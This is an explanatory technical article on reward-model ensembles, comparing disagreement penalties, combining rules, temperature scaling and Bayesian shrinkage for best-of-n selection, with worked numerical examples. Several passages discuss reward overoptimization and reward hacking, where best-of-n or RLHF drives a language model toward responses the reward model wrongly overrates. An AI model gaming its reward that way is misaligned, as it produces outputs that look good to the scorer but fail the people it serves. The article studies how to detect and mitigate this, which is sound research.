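# Disagreement among reward models as a signal for choosing responses, and how it complements calibration

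## Reward models, ensembles and calibration

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model learns to write responses that score highly. They also use them to choose among finished responses. Both uses favor high-scoring responses, including poor ones that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

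Two common precautions are recalibration and ensembles. Recalibration adjusts a reward model's scores so that the probabilities they imply match what people actually choose. An ensemble is a set of reward models, called members, that score the same responses, and a wide spread among their scores can serve as a warning. Recalibration takes almost no computation once a model exists, while an ensemble requires more computation for training, scoring or both. The practical question is whether disagreement among members helps in picking better responses, and whether it does anything that a well-calibrated single model would not.

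### Learning scores from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons. A labeller, human or AI, reads a prompt with two responses, A and B, and marks the better one. To get from such marks to numbers, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does, and the formula becomes

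P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The margin is the difference r(A) − r(B). If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the margin is 1, and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A margin of 0 gives 0.5 and a margin of 3 gives 0.95.

The network is usually a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into the score. Training lowers the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the labelled pairs. For the pair above, this loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and each training step raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

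The simplest test of the result is pair accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50 per cent. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, calls this "win rate". But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) uses "win rate" for the share of prompts on which a language model's response after RLHF or reranking scores higher than one from the model beforehand.

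Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model. It samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. The language model needs no further training, but the distribution of returned responses still differs from the model's own, and n limits by how much. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Pair accuracy is an imperfect guide to how well best-of-n will work, because it averages over all kinds of pairs, while best-of-n depends on the very top of the ranking.

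Since the loss depends only on score differences, adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt does not change it. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 become 11.5 and 10.5, and the margin is still 1. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the same holds for any prompt offset, a constant C(x) that depends only on the prompt x. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) add in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that even unlimited comparisons would not determine this offset.

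Within one prompt, the offset is harmless because it changes every candidate's score by the same amount, so best-of-n returns the same response. Across prompts, it makes raw scores incomparable, so a response that scores 8 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 3 on another. To constrain the offset, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the loss that penalises the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. For scores of 11.5 and 10.5, that square is 484, while for 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same margin, it is zero. The offset is not arbitrary in reward models that learn from grades on single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", so they do not need this term.

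### Calibration

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Calibration is the match between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it with the example that, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. For a pair of responses, the confidence is the probability the model gives to the response it scores higher, so it is never below 0.5.

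Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. One sorts the pairs into bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct choices, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of pairs. Here is an invented test on 100 pairs, with the empty bins left out:

| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
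|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.00 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.05. This model is overconfident, especially when its confidence is highest. *RewardUQ* enters every pair twice, once in each order, because the order of the responses is arbitrary. With symmetric bins, this doesn't change the ECE.

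A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its correct choices from its wrong ones. The model in the table chooses correctly on 66 of the 100 pairs. A second model that made the same choices with a confidence of 0.66 in each would have an ECE of zero, but it would be as confident in the 34 wrong choices as in the 66 correct ones.

The standard fix, which Guo and colleagues recommend, is temperature scaling. It divides every margin by one positive number T, the temperature, chosen to minimize loss on labelled pairs outside the training set. A T of 2, for example, turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.81. Dividing by a positive number never changes a margin's sign, so pair accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of a model's outputs guaranteed to preserve accuracy.

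### Building an ensemble

An ensemble of reward models is informative only if its members differ, and they should differ most on inputs that the training data cover least. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) give the usual explanation that models trained on the same finite data may fit the labels about equally well but still make different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

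The simplest way to build an ensemble is to fine-tune the same pretrained language model several times on the same labelled pairs with different random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the data. Training each member on its own random sample of the pairs, drawn with replacement, adds more variety because each sample repeats some pairs and omits others.

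A method that takes more compute is to vary the pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave them 25 reward models for every task and model size, which they could combine into five-member ensembles whose members differed either in the pretraining run or only in the fine-tuning seed.

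In the ensembles that need the least compute, members share nearly all their weights. One large network, the backbone, processes the prompt and response once, and many small "heads" each turn its output into a score. *RewardUQ* tests 20 such heads, each with two layers. It also tests eight low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inside the backbone's layers that give members more room to differ. Dropout instead switches off a random part of the network at each pass and treats the passes as members. Small heads on one backbone could easily converge on the same answer, so both *RewardUQ* and Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, penalise each head for moving far from its own random starting weights. Members may still make the same errors, however, because of the parts they share.

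Members can also score on different scales. If one member's scores run from −2 to 2 and another's from −20 to 20, a plain average mostly reflects the second. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, therefore shift and rescale each member's scores before combining them, using constants fitted on separate data. They call the results calibrated scores, meaning only that the scores share a scale. Unlike calibration in the sense above, this implies nothing about probabilities. The mean is then the obvious way to combine the scores, though some researchers prefer the median, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for spread.

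### Two levels of disagreement

Response-level disagreement is the variance or standard deviation of the members' scores for one response. Pair-level disagreement is the spread of the members' margins, or of their predicted preference probabilities, for one pair. Three invented members and one pair show how the two relate:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Margin | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
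| Member 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Member 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Member 3 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.28 |

The margins vary more than either column of scores because the members that score A high score B low. If each member's two scores had risen and fallen together, the margins would have varied less than the scores. Differing prompt offsets make the scores move together in this way, so a wide spread in the members' scores for one response could reflect either those offsets or disagreement about the response itself.

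It also matters whether disagreement is measured in margins or probabilities. Singhal and colleagues use the variance of margins to pick pairs, and Formenti and colleagues use the variance of probabilities. If two members give margins of 4 and 8, the margins are far apart, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.98 and nearly 1.00, are close. A spread in margins can therefore reflect a difference over how much better A is, even when every member gives a high probability that A is better.

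Disagreement among reward models measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little training data and would shrink with more. It does not measure aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variation in people's preferences and remains however much data is added. Suppose two reward models both give a probability of 0.5 that the first response in a pair is preferred, while on another pair one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05. The mean is 0.5 for both pairs, so any recalibration of the mean treats them alike.

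The spread of an ensemble's predictions separates two kinds of uncertainty about which response is better. *RewardUQ* splits the total variance of the preference label into the variance of the members' probabilities (the epistemic part) and the average of p(1 − p) over the members (the aleatoric part). If two members both predict 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric. If they predict 0.95 and 0.05, the total is still 0.25, but 0.2025 is epistemic and only 0.0475 is aleatoric. A better judge could probably settle the pair on which the members disagree, but could add little on a pair that divides people evenly. Xu and colleagues use this argument to support consulting a stronger judge only when epistemic uncertainty is high.

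How well the ensemble separates epistemic uncertainty from divided opinion depends on the quality of its members. A member that has learnt nothing about a topic also tends to give a probability near 0.5, and if all of them do so, their lack of knowledge looks like divided opinion. Members may also agree on the wrong preference, as Formenti and colleagues warn, and then the epistemic part is small although the error is large.

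### Three decisions called selection

Researchers use "selection" for three decisions: which response to choose, which pairs to trust, and which pairs to have labelled. A method that succeeds at one may not succeed at another, so each needs its own evidence.

Methods that choose among responses to one prompt, such as best-of-n, can rank each response by its mean score minus a disagreement penalty, which grows with the spread of that response's scores across the reward models. The penalty helps if it selects a better response than the mean alone would.

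Pair-level disagreement is suited to deciding which pairs to trust, but it can't show which response is better, because swapping the two responses changes the sign of every margin and leaves the spread the same. Users can discard a suspect pair, for example, or pass it to a slower language model that reasons before it gives a verdict. Xu and colleagues do the latter, using the uncertainty estimate of a single model. To test whether disagreement identifies unreliable pairs, one can check whether wrong choices are more common among pairs with high disagreement.

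Collecting new labels, by contrast, aims to improve the reward model itself, so the natural measure of success is the improvement per label compared with labelling randomly drawn pairs. A pair on which the reward model is unreliable is not always worth labelling, because a new label adds little information when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. Selecting pairs by disagreement also misses those on which all ensemble members make the same mistake.

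One system may make several of these decisions in turn. In the method of Singhal and colleagues, the language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model in the ensemble votes for the response it scores highest. When the votes scatter, the system sends a pair of responses to an expensive source of labels, the "oracle". The pair consists of the top-scoring response of one randomly drawn member and the response whose margin against it varies most across the ensemble, after filtering out pairs that look like toss-ups. When the votes mostly agree, the system instead picks the pair for which the members' average probability is furthest from 0.5 and uses the label that average implies. Both sets of labels train the language model, but only the oracle's labels train the reward models, so the ensemble is never trained on its own predictions.

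## Theory: when an adjustment changes the chosen response

Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so an adjustment can improve it only by changing that order. For example, a reward model that scores two responses 1.6 and 1.5 selects the same one as a model that scores them 16 and 2. Ordinary recalibration does not change the order of a single model's scores. Whether an ensemble's disagreement changes the order depends on the rule that combines the members' scores.

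Here is an invented example with three members and two responses to one prompt:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Member 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Member 3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.0 |
| Mean | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Variance | 0.507 | 0.007 | 0.607 |

The variance here is the sum of squared distances from the mean divided by three, whereas the standard deviations in the earlier three-member example use a divisor of two. Members 1 and 2 prefer A, member 3 prefers B by a wider margin, and the mean favors A by 0.1. The members nearly agree about B and disagree widely about A.

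### Recalibrating a single score

If we treat the mean as the score of a single model and apply temperature scaling with T = 2, the scores become 0.80 and 0.75, and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A falls from 0.525 to 0.512. A still has the higher score, as it would at any temperature.

The same holds for every strictly increasing function f, meaning one for which s > t implies f(s) > f(t). Applying f to the scores of two responses preserves their order, and equal scores stay equal, so the recalibrated margin f(r(A)) − f(r(B)) has the same sign as r(A) − r(B). Pair accuracy depends only on these signs, so it cannot change. Best-of-n also returns the same response, because a candidate that outscores all the others before recalibration still does so afterwards. The function can differ between prompts, as long as all responses to the same prompt go through the same one.

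Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, makes the same point about best-of-n and shows roughly how much it matters. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21 per cent of the gain that perfect selection would bring over a random choice. Adding the right constant to each prompt's scores would make their levels more accurate but would not change the 21 per cent.

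Temperature scaling also preserves the order of pairs by confidence, since it divides every margin by the same number. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies when reasoning models should withhold an answer, notes this for questions with two options. The least confident tenth of pairs therefore stays the same, but the number of pairs below a fixed threshold can change. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.73 drops to 0.62, which would matter to a system that abstains on every pair below 0.7.

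The proof needs f to be strictly increasing, but some popular methods only guarantee that it never decreases. Isotonic regression, which *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes for models that score reasoning steps, fits a step function, so all scores on the same step become equal. If 1.5 and 1.6 fall on the same step, A and B tie and the choice between them is random. This can lower the quality of the chosen response. In Landesberg's illustration, four candidates have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and choosing with a judge that ties them all gives an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90.

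A flexible recalibration function may also decrease in places unless its training prevents this. *MLPlatt* (2026), a method for recalibrating ranking models, penalises such decreases. Without the penalty, the order changed noticeably in 2.20 per cent of 100,000 product listings, and with the penalty at full strength it changed in none.

### Corrections that can reorder responses

A correction that depends on something besides the score can reverse the ranking of two responses. The simplest one subtracts a fixed amount for each character in a response. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty of 0.001 per character as a baseline. At that rate, if A scores 0.1 higher than B, B overtakes A when A is more than 100 characters longer.

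Their own method estimates the effect of length by fitting a smooth curve of score against length over thousands of responses, giving the most weight at each point to responses of similar length. It then subtracts the difference between the curve's values at the two responses' lengths from the margin. If the curve is at 1.3 for responses as long as A and at 1.0 for responses as long as B, the margin becomes 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and B wins. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length on average. Where longer responses really are better, the curve includes some of that quality and the correction removes it. Huang and colleagues call this calibration, but it is meant to correct a bias in the ranking, not the predicted probabilities. It can therefore change pair accuracy, which rose on average in their tests.

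Putting the members' scores on a common scale before averaging, as Afrin and Shihab do, can also change the chosen response. Rescaling preserves each member's ranking of the responses but changes how much its margin counts in the mean. Suppose the scores of members 1 and 2 usually spread twice as widely as member 3's, so we divide them by 2. The margins become 0.30, 0.35 and −1.0, the mean margin is −0.12, and B wins. Giving each member its own temperature works the same way.

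Even applying the same function to every member's scores can reverse the choice, if the function is curved and is applied before averaging. Passing each score through the sigmoid gives 0.88, 0.90 and 0.65 for A, and 0.80, 0.82 and 0.83 for B. The averages are 0.809 and 0.817, so B is chosen. The sigmoid flattens at high scores, so A's two high scores raise its average only a little, while its low score lowers it more. The effect resembles subtracting a penalty for disagreement.

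### Rules for combining the members

Six rules cover most of what researchers have tried. This is how each treats the example:

| Rule | What it computes for a response | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of the members' scores | 1.60 | 1.50 | A |
| Median | middle score | 2.00 | 1.50 | A |
| Majority vote | number of members that score it highest | 2 | 1 | A |
| Minimum | lowest score | 0.60 | 1.40 | B |
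| Variance penalty | mean minus λ times the variance, here with λ = 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.50 | B |
| Standard deviation penalty | mean minus the standard deviation | 0.89 | 1.42 | B |

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compare the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. They point out that the mean does not protect against a member that scores a bad response far too high, because its error still raises the average. The minimum protects against this as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response, and it has no coefficient to tune, but it can be too cautious. The variance penalty falls between the mean and the minimum, and λ = 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues also try the median, and they subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a recommender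 system that ranks whole lists of items, multiplies the standard deviation by an adjustable coefficient.

### When a penalty flips a pair

Write M for a response's mean score and V for its variance, and suppose A has the higher mean. The variance penalty selects B if M(B) − λV(B) > M(A) − λV(A), which rearranges to

λ × (V(A) − V(B)) > M(A) − M(B).

So the adjustment changes the chosen response only if the response with the higher mean also has the higher variance, by enough to outweigh the gap in means. In the example, the variances differ by 0.5 and the means by 0.1, so any λ above 0.2 selects B. If the adjustment uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, any coefficient above 0.16 selects B.

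The right λ for a variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores, so a λ that works for one ensemble may be far too strong or too weak for another. Dividing every score by T divides the means by T but the variances by T squared, so the penalty shrinks faster than the gap between the means. At λ = 0.5, a T above 2.5 makes A the choice again. Temperature scaling never reorders the means, but applying it before a variance penalty can change the penalised choice. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the means.

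Prompt offsets cause more trouble. Suppose member 3's scores for both responses rise by 2, a change that no comparison between the two responses could detect. A's scores are now 2.0, 2.2 and 2.6, and B's are 1.4, 1.5 and 3.6. The mean still favors A by 0.1, and the votes are the same. But the minimum now selects A, and so does the variance penalty, because B's variance has risen to 1.03 and A's has fallen to 0.06. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the median and the minimum are meaningless when members have different offsets, and this example shows that variance penalties have the same problem. Afrin and Shihab note that rescaling each member with constants fitted across many prompts does not solve this, because the offsets vary from prompt to prompt.

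The difference in variance, V(A) − V(B), equals the covariance, across members, between the margin r(A) − r(B) and the sum r(A) + r(B). Training on comparisons constrains only the margin, so whether the penalty flips the pair depends partly on something the training labels do not determine. Eisenstein and colleagues add a loss term that pulls the sum towards zero, which keeps the offsets small. If this term forced the sum to exactly zero for every member, A and B would have equal variances and the penalty could never flip the pair.

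With more than two candidates, one can subtract each ensemble member's average score over all the responses to the prompt. This removes the members' offsets and leaves their disagreement about how a response compares with the rest. Penalizing that disagreement makes sense for best-of-16, but not for a single pair, because the subtraction makes the two responses' variances equal and the penalty cannot change which one is chosen.

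### Why pair-level disagreement cannot pick a response

Swapping the two responses doesn't change pair-level disagreement. In the example, the variance is 0.607 for the margins and 0.034 for the probabilities, whichever response comes first. A rule that uses only the disagreement must therefore pick the same position in both orders. If it picks the first response, it selects A in one order and B in the other, so the choice depends only on the order.

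Response-level disagreement, unlike pair-level disagreement, can favor one of the responses because V(A) − V(B) changes sign when they swap places. Pair-level disagreement only indicates how far to trust a choice already made. In the example, the choice deserves little trust because the mean margin of 0.1 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.78. The spread is also large compared with that of real ensembles. Formenti and colleagues found that the variance of five members' probabilities exceeded 0.02 on only 8.93 per cent of 37,614 held-out pairs.

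### Noise and the prior mean

A penalty can change which of two responses is chosen, but the change should help only under certain conditions. One argument for penalties starts from the fact that the winner's score is usually too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even if every estimate is unbiased. The winning estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is truly best, and that estimate is right on average. But the winner's true value is at most that of the best option. So on average, the winning estimate is at least as high as the winner's true value.

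The gap grows with the number of options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options with equal true values and independent estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85, and the highest of ten by 1.54.

A response whose winning score is inflated may still be the best choice. That depends on the candidates' expected true quality given their scores. Let a response's mean score y equal its true quality q plus a Gaussian error with mean zero and variance V. A prior describes how plausible each value of q was before scoring. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, the expected value of q is y. A larger V makes q less certain but doesn't change its expected value, so ranking the responses by mean score is already best. If the members'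 variances are used as the error variances, A is better than B with a probability of about 0.56, so a penalty that switches to B would more often choose the worse response.

True quality does not range over all values equally, however. Give q a Gaussian prior with mean μ and variance τ², and its expected value after scoring becomes

μ + b × (y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + V).

*SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts by experiment, uses this formula to correct the measured gains of its winning prompts. The factor b lies between 0 and 1. The correction barely changes a precise score but moves a noisy one most of the way to the prior mean. In *SAGE*'s data, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points and the measurements had an average standard error of 3.05, so the correction left a typical result at only about a quarter of its original distance from the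 prior mean.

For the example with τ² = 1, b is 0.66 for A and 0.99 for B. The choice then depends on the prior mean:

| Prior | Expected quality of A | Expected quality of B | Probability that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.60 | 1.50 | 0.56 |
| Mean 0, variance 1 | 1.06 | 1.49 | 0.23 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 2.07 | 1.51 | 0.83 |

If responses to this prompt typically have a quality of 0, A's high scores are probably partly luck, and B is the better choice. If they typically have a quality of 3, both responses look poor, but A's low scores are more likely to be a mistake because the members disagree about A, so A is better. The better choice changes from B to A at a prior mean of about 1.30. The variance penalty selects B in every row, which is right in the second row and wrong in the other two.

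Shrinkage lowers a score by V × (y − μ) / (τ² + V), so the ideal variance penalty has λ = (y − μ) / (τ² + V). For A, this λ is 1.06 when the prior mean is 0 and −0.93 when it is 3. A negative λ is a bonus for disagreement. A fixed positive λ is therefore too large for responses just above the prior mean, too small for those far above it, and of the wrong sign for those below it.

Shrinkage also never moves a response's score past the prior mean, whereas a fixed penalty can push a score from above the mean to below it. The penalty can therefore rank a response that is probably better than average below one that is probably worse than average.

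When all candidates have equally noisy scores, expected quality rises with the raw score under any prior, so raw scores already give the best order (Coey and Hung, 2022, *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*). Unequal noise creates the problem. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes that selecting everything above a raw-score cutoff then admits too many members of the noisier group, and worse ones, because more of them pass by luck.

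Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy requires someone to supply the prior. For one prompt, the average score of a batch of sampled responses is a natural estimate of μ, and it also includes the prompt offset. This suggests that a penalty is more likely to help in best-of-n than on ordinary labelled pairs. The leading candidates in a large sample nearly all score above the average, where shrinkage lowers noisy scores, as a penalty does. Many responses in labelled pairs score below the average, where a penalty still lowers noisy scores but shrinkage would raise them.

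A bad guess at the prior mean can undo the benefit. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), which concerns the results of experiments, finds that shrinkage towards zero performs worse as the true average effect moves away from zero. Small errors in the prior do less harm. Coey and Hung prove that the loss from using an estimated prior falls with the square of the prior's error, because a slightly wrong prior misorders only options that are nearly tied, and choosing the wrong one of those loses little.

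The error variance is also a guess. If the members' errors were independent, the error variance of their mean would be only about a third of the variance among them. Using that smaller value in the example gives the same choice under all three priors. Errors that the members share would increase the error variance by an amount that cannot be determined from the variance among them.

A penalty on top of shrinkage needs a different justification, because shrinkage already accounts for the noise. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) analyses a rule that subtracts one standard deviation of the remaining uncertainty from the expected value. Compared with choosing the response with the highest expected value, this rule never makes a more uncertain choice, and any expected performance it loses is at most the reduction in that standard deviation. The rule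 may suit a user who wants to avoid bad surprises, but it won't pick the better response more often under the Gaussian model.

### Penalties without a prior

The theory of learning from a fixed dataset gives another reason to use penalties. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two options. One has a true value of 1 and many measurements, and the other has a true value of 0 and a single measurement. If each measurement has an error variance of 1, the worse option looks better at least 16 per cent of the time, however many measurements the better one has. The textbook recommends ranking options by a lower confidence bound, which is the average minus a penalty that is larger for options with fewer measurements, so that an option is less likely to win because of a single lucky measurement.

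The same penalty would have done harm if the option with one measurement had been the better one. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes the trade-off as fewer overestimation errors but more underestimation errors. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proves that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, adding a bonus for it and using the plain average all have nearly the best possible worst-case loss, so worst-case loss gives little basis for choosing among them. It also proves that no rule is close to the best on every problem.

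The penalty has an advantage when there are many options. In simulations with two options, Xiao and colleagues found that the penalty and the bonus each did better on half of the problems. As they added options, the penalty became the best of the three rules on a growing share. Their explanation is that if a random subset of the options has plentiful data, the penalty's guarantee is worse than the bonus's only when that subset contains exactly the worst options. The chance of this is one in two with two options and plentiful data on one, and one in 252 with ten options and plentiful data on five. Much the same argument applies to the penalty's advantage over the plain average.

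A penalty on the scale of the standard deviation also comes with a guarantee. Suppose each response's mean score is within some bound of its true quality, and the rule subtracts that bound from the mean. The chosen response is then worse than the best one by at most twice the best one's bound. This is because the chosen response's true quality is at least its penalised score, which is at least the best response's penalised score. The best response's penalised score is in turn below its true quality by at most twice its bound. With a rule that picks the highest mean, the loss can be as large as the sum of the best response's bound and the chosen one's, so a bad response with a noisy score can lead to a large loss.

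The guarantee is useful if the members score the best response reliably. This is plausible for routine prompts with many competent candidates. It is less plausible when the best answer is unusual, because the members are then likely to disagree about it and the penalty may discard it.

### When disagreement accompanies overestimation

The analysis so far assumes that errors are zero on average at every level of disagreement. The case for a penalty is stronger if the responses that members disagree about also tend to be scored too high. If the average overestimate is c times the variance, subtracting c times the variance corrects it exactly, so the variance penalty with λ = c is right even under a flat prior.

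*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives a reason to expect this. A reward model is fairly accurate on typical responses, but as n grows, best-of-n returns more unusual ones, which can score highly because of features, such as formatting, that correlated with quality in the training data. Yu and colleagues subtract λ times an uncertainty estimate from a single reward model's score. The estimate is the error of a small network trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, so it tends to be large on unusual ones. They prove, for a simplified linear case and under strong assumptions, that the expected advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to the square root of log n.

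Part of the inflation they describe is the optimizer's curse again, and shrinkage already accounts for it. Even if the reward model overrates unusual responses as often as it underrates them, best-of-n will still return the overrated ones. The second argument for a penalty also requires the scores of unusual responses to be too high on average before any selection. Training a language model against the reward model could well cause this, since it moves the responses towards whatever the reward model overrates.

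The simplest case is an ensemble with one mistaken member. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which one member scored an off-topic response above average even though its true reward was low. If one of three members overestimates a response by d and the other two are exactly right, the mean is too high by d/3 and the variance is 2d²/9. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is d²/9, which cancels the error exactly when d = 3. The penalty is only a third of the error when d = 1 and twice the error when d = 6.

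If the mistaken member is too low by d, the variance is the same, but the penalty lowers a mean that is already too low. The median limits the effect of one mistaken member in either direction, while the minimum does so only for overestimates. In the example, A's scores are 2.0, 2.2 and 0.6, and their variance is 0.507 whichever members are mistaken. If member 3 fails to reward something good about A, the penalty rejects the better response. If members 1 and 2 both over-reward something in A and member 3 does not, the penalty correctly rejects A, but the median and the majority vote choose it.

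## Theory: which errors disagreement reveals

A disagreement penalty can respond to an error only if the error makes the ensemble members' scores differ. If all members overrate a response by the same amount, their mean is too high but their spread does not change. Afrin and Shihab split an ensemble's error into the part that shows up as disagreement and the part that stays in the mean.

### Shared and individual errors

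Afrin and Shihab write each member's score for a response as the sum of the response's true quality, the member's offset for the prompt, and an error. The error varies from response to response and averages zero over the responses the language model might write to that prompt.

Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, which is independent of c and of the other members' individual parts. For example, if the labellers tended to favor long answers, every member trained on their labels might overrate long answers, and that error would be part of c. Averaging J members leaves c unchanged but divides the variance of the individual part by J, so the variance of the mean's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

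Let σ² be the variance of one member's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of two members. Only the shared part makes their errors correlate, so Var(c) = ρσ² and Var(u) = (1 − ρ)σ². Substituting these gives

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

Disagreement depends only on the individual parts. Every member's score contains the same true quality and the same c, and both drop out when we subtract the mean score. What remains is the spread of J independent individual errors around their own average. With a divisor of J, its expected value is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, so

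expected disagreement = σ² × (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

The two quantities add up to σ². Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with less disagreement therefore has the less accurate mean. Afrin and Shihab also compute an effective number of members, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), which is how many members with independent errors would give an equally accurate mean. For four members and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

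| Correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 | 1.08 |

As the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement falls by four fifths while the variance of the mean's error rises by almost half. Anyone who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the worse ensemble more. Adding members does not help much, because the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand members are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's audit with real reward models, four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

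Within one ensemble, σ² can differ between responses, and higher disagreement can then indicate a less reliable mean score. Suppose Var(c) is 0.5 for every response, but Var(u) is 0.5 for familiar responses and 2 for unusual ones. With four members, expected disagreement is 0.375 for familiar responses and 1.5 for unusual ones, while the variance of the mean's error is 0.625 and 1.0. Disagreement is four times as high for unusual responses, but error variance is only 1.6 times as high. If all responses had the same variances and the errors were Gaussian, a response's disagreement would be statistically independent of the error in its mean score, so it would not help identify less reliable scores.

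### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

A more sophisticated statistic than the variance would not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the members' scores can identify a shared error without further assumptions. The proof has three steps:

1. Start with any explanation of the scores, meaning a true quality for each response and an error for each member on each response.
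2. Choose a number h for each response, with an average of zero over the responses to the prompt. Add h to the response's true quality and subtract it from every member's error.
3. Each score is the sum of quality, offset and error, so every score stays the same, and so does the disagreement. But the error of the mean has changed by h.

Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so the scores cannot show which is right. The example from the previous section, where the members score A 2.0, 2.2 and 0.6 and B 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, has at least these two explanations:

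| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| True quality if the mean is right | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| True quality if all members overrate A by 0.5 and underrate B by 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

A is better under one explanation and B under the other. Any rule that uses only the scores makes the same choice in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

An assumption about how shared errors arise can narrow the explanations, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption being right. Another option is an outside check, such as human labels, a program that verifies answers to mathematical problems, or a judge with different weaknesses. Recalibration already includes such a check because it uses labelled pairs. Those labels can reveal overconfidence caused by a shared error, even when the ensemble's members agree. But temperature scaling then lowers the confidence of every pair without identifying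 the responses that the members overrate.

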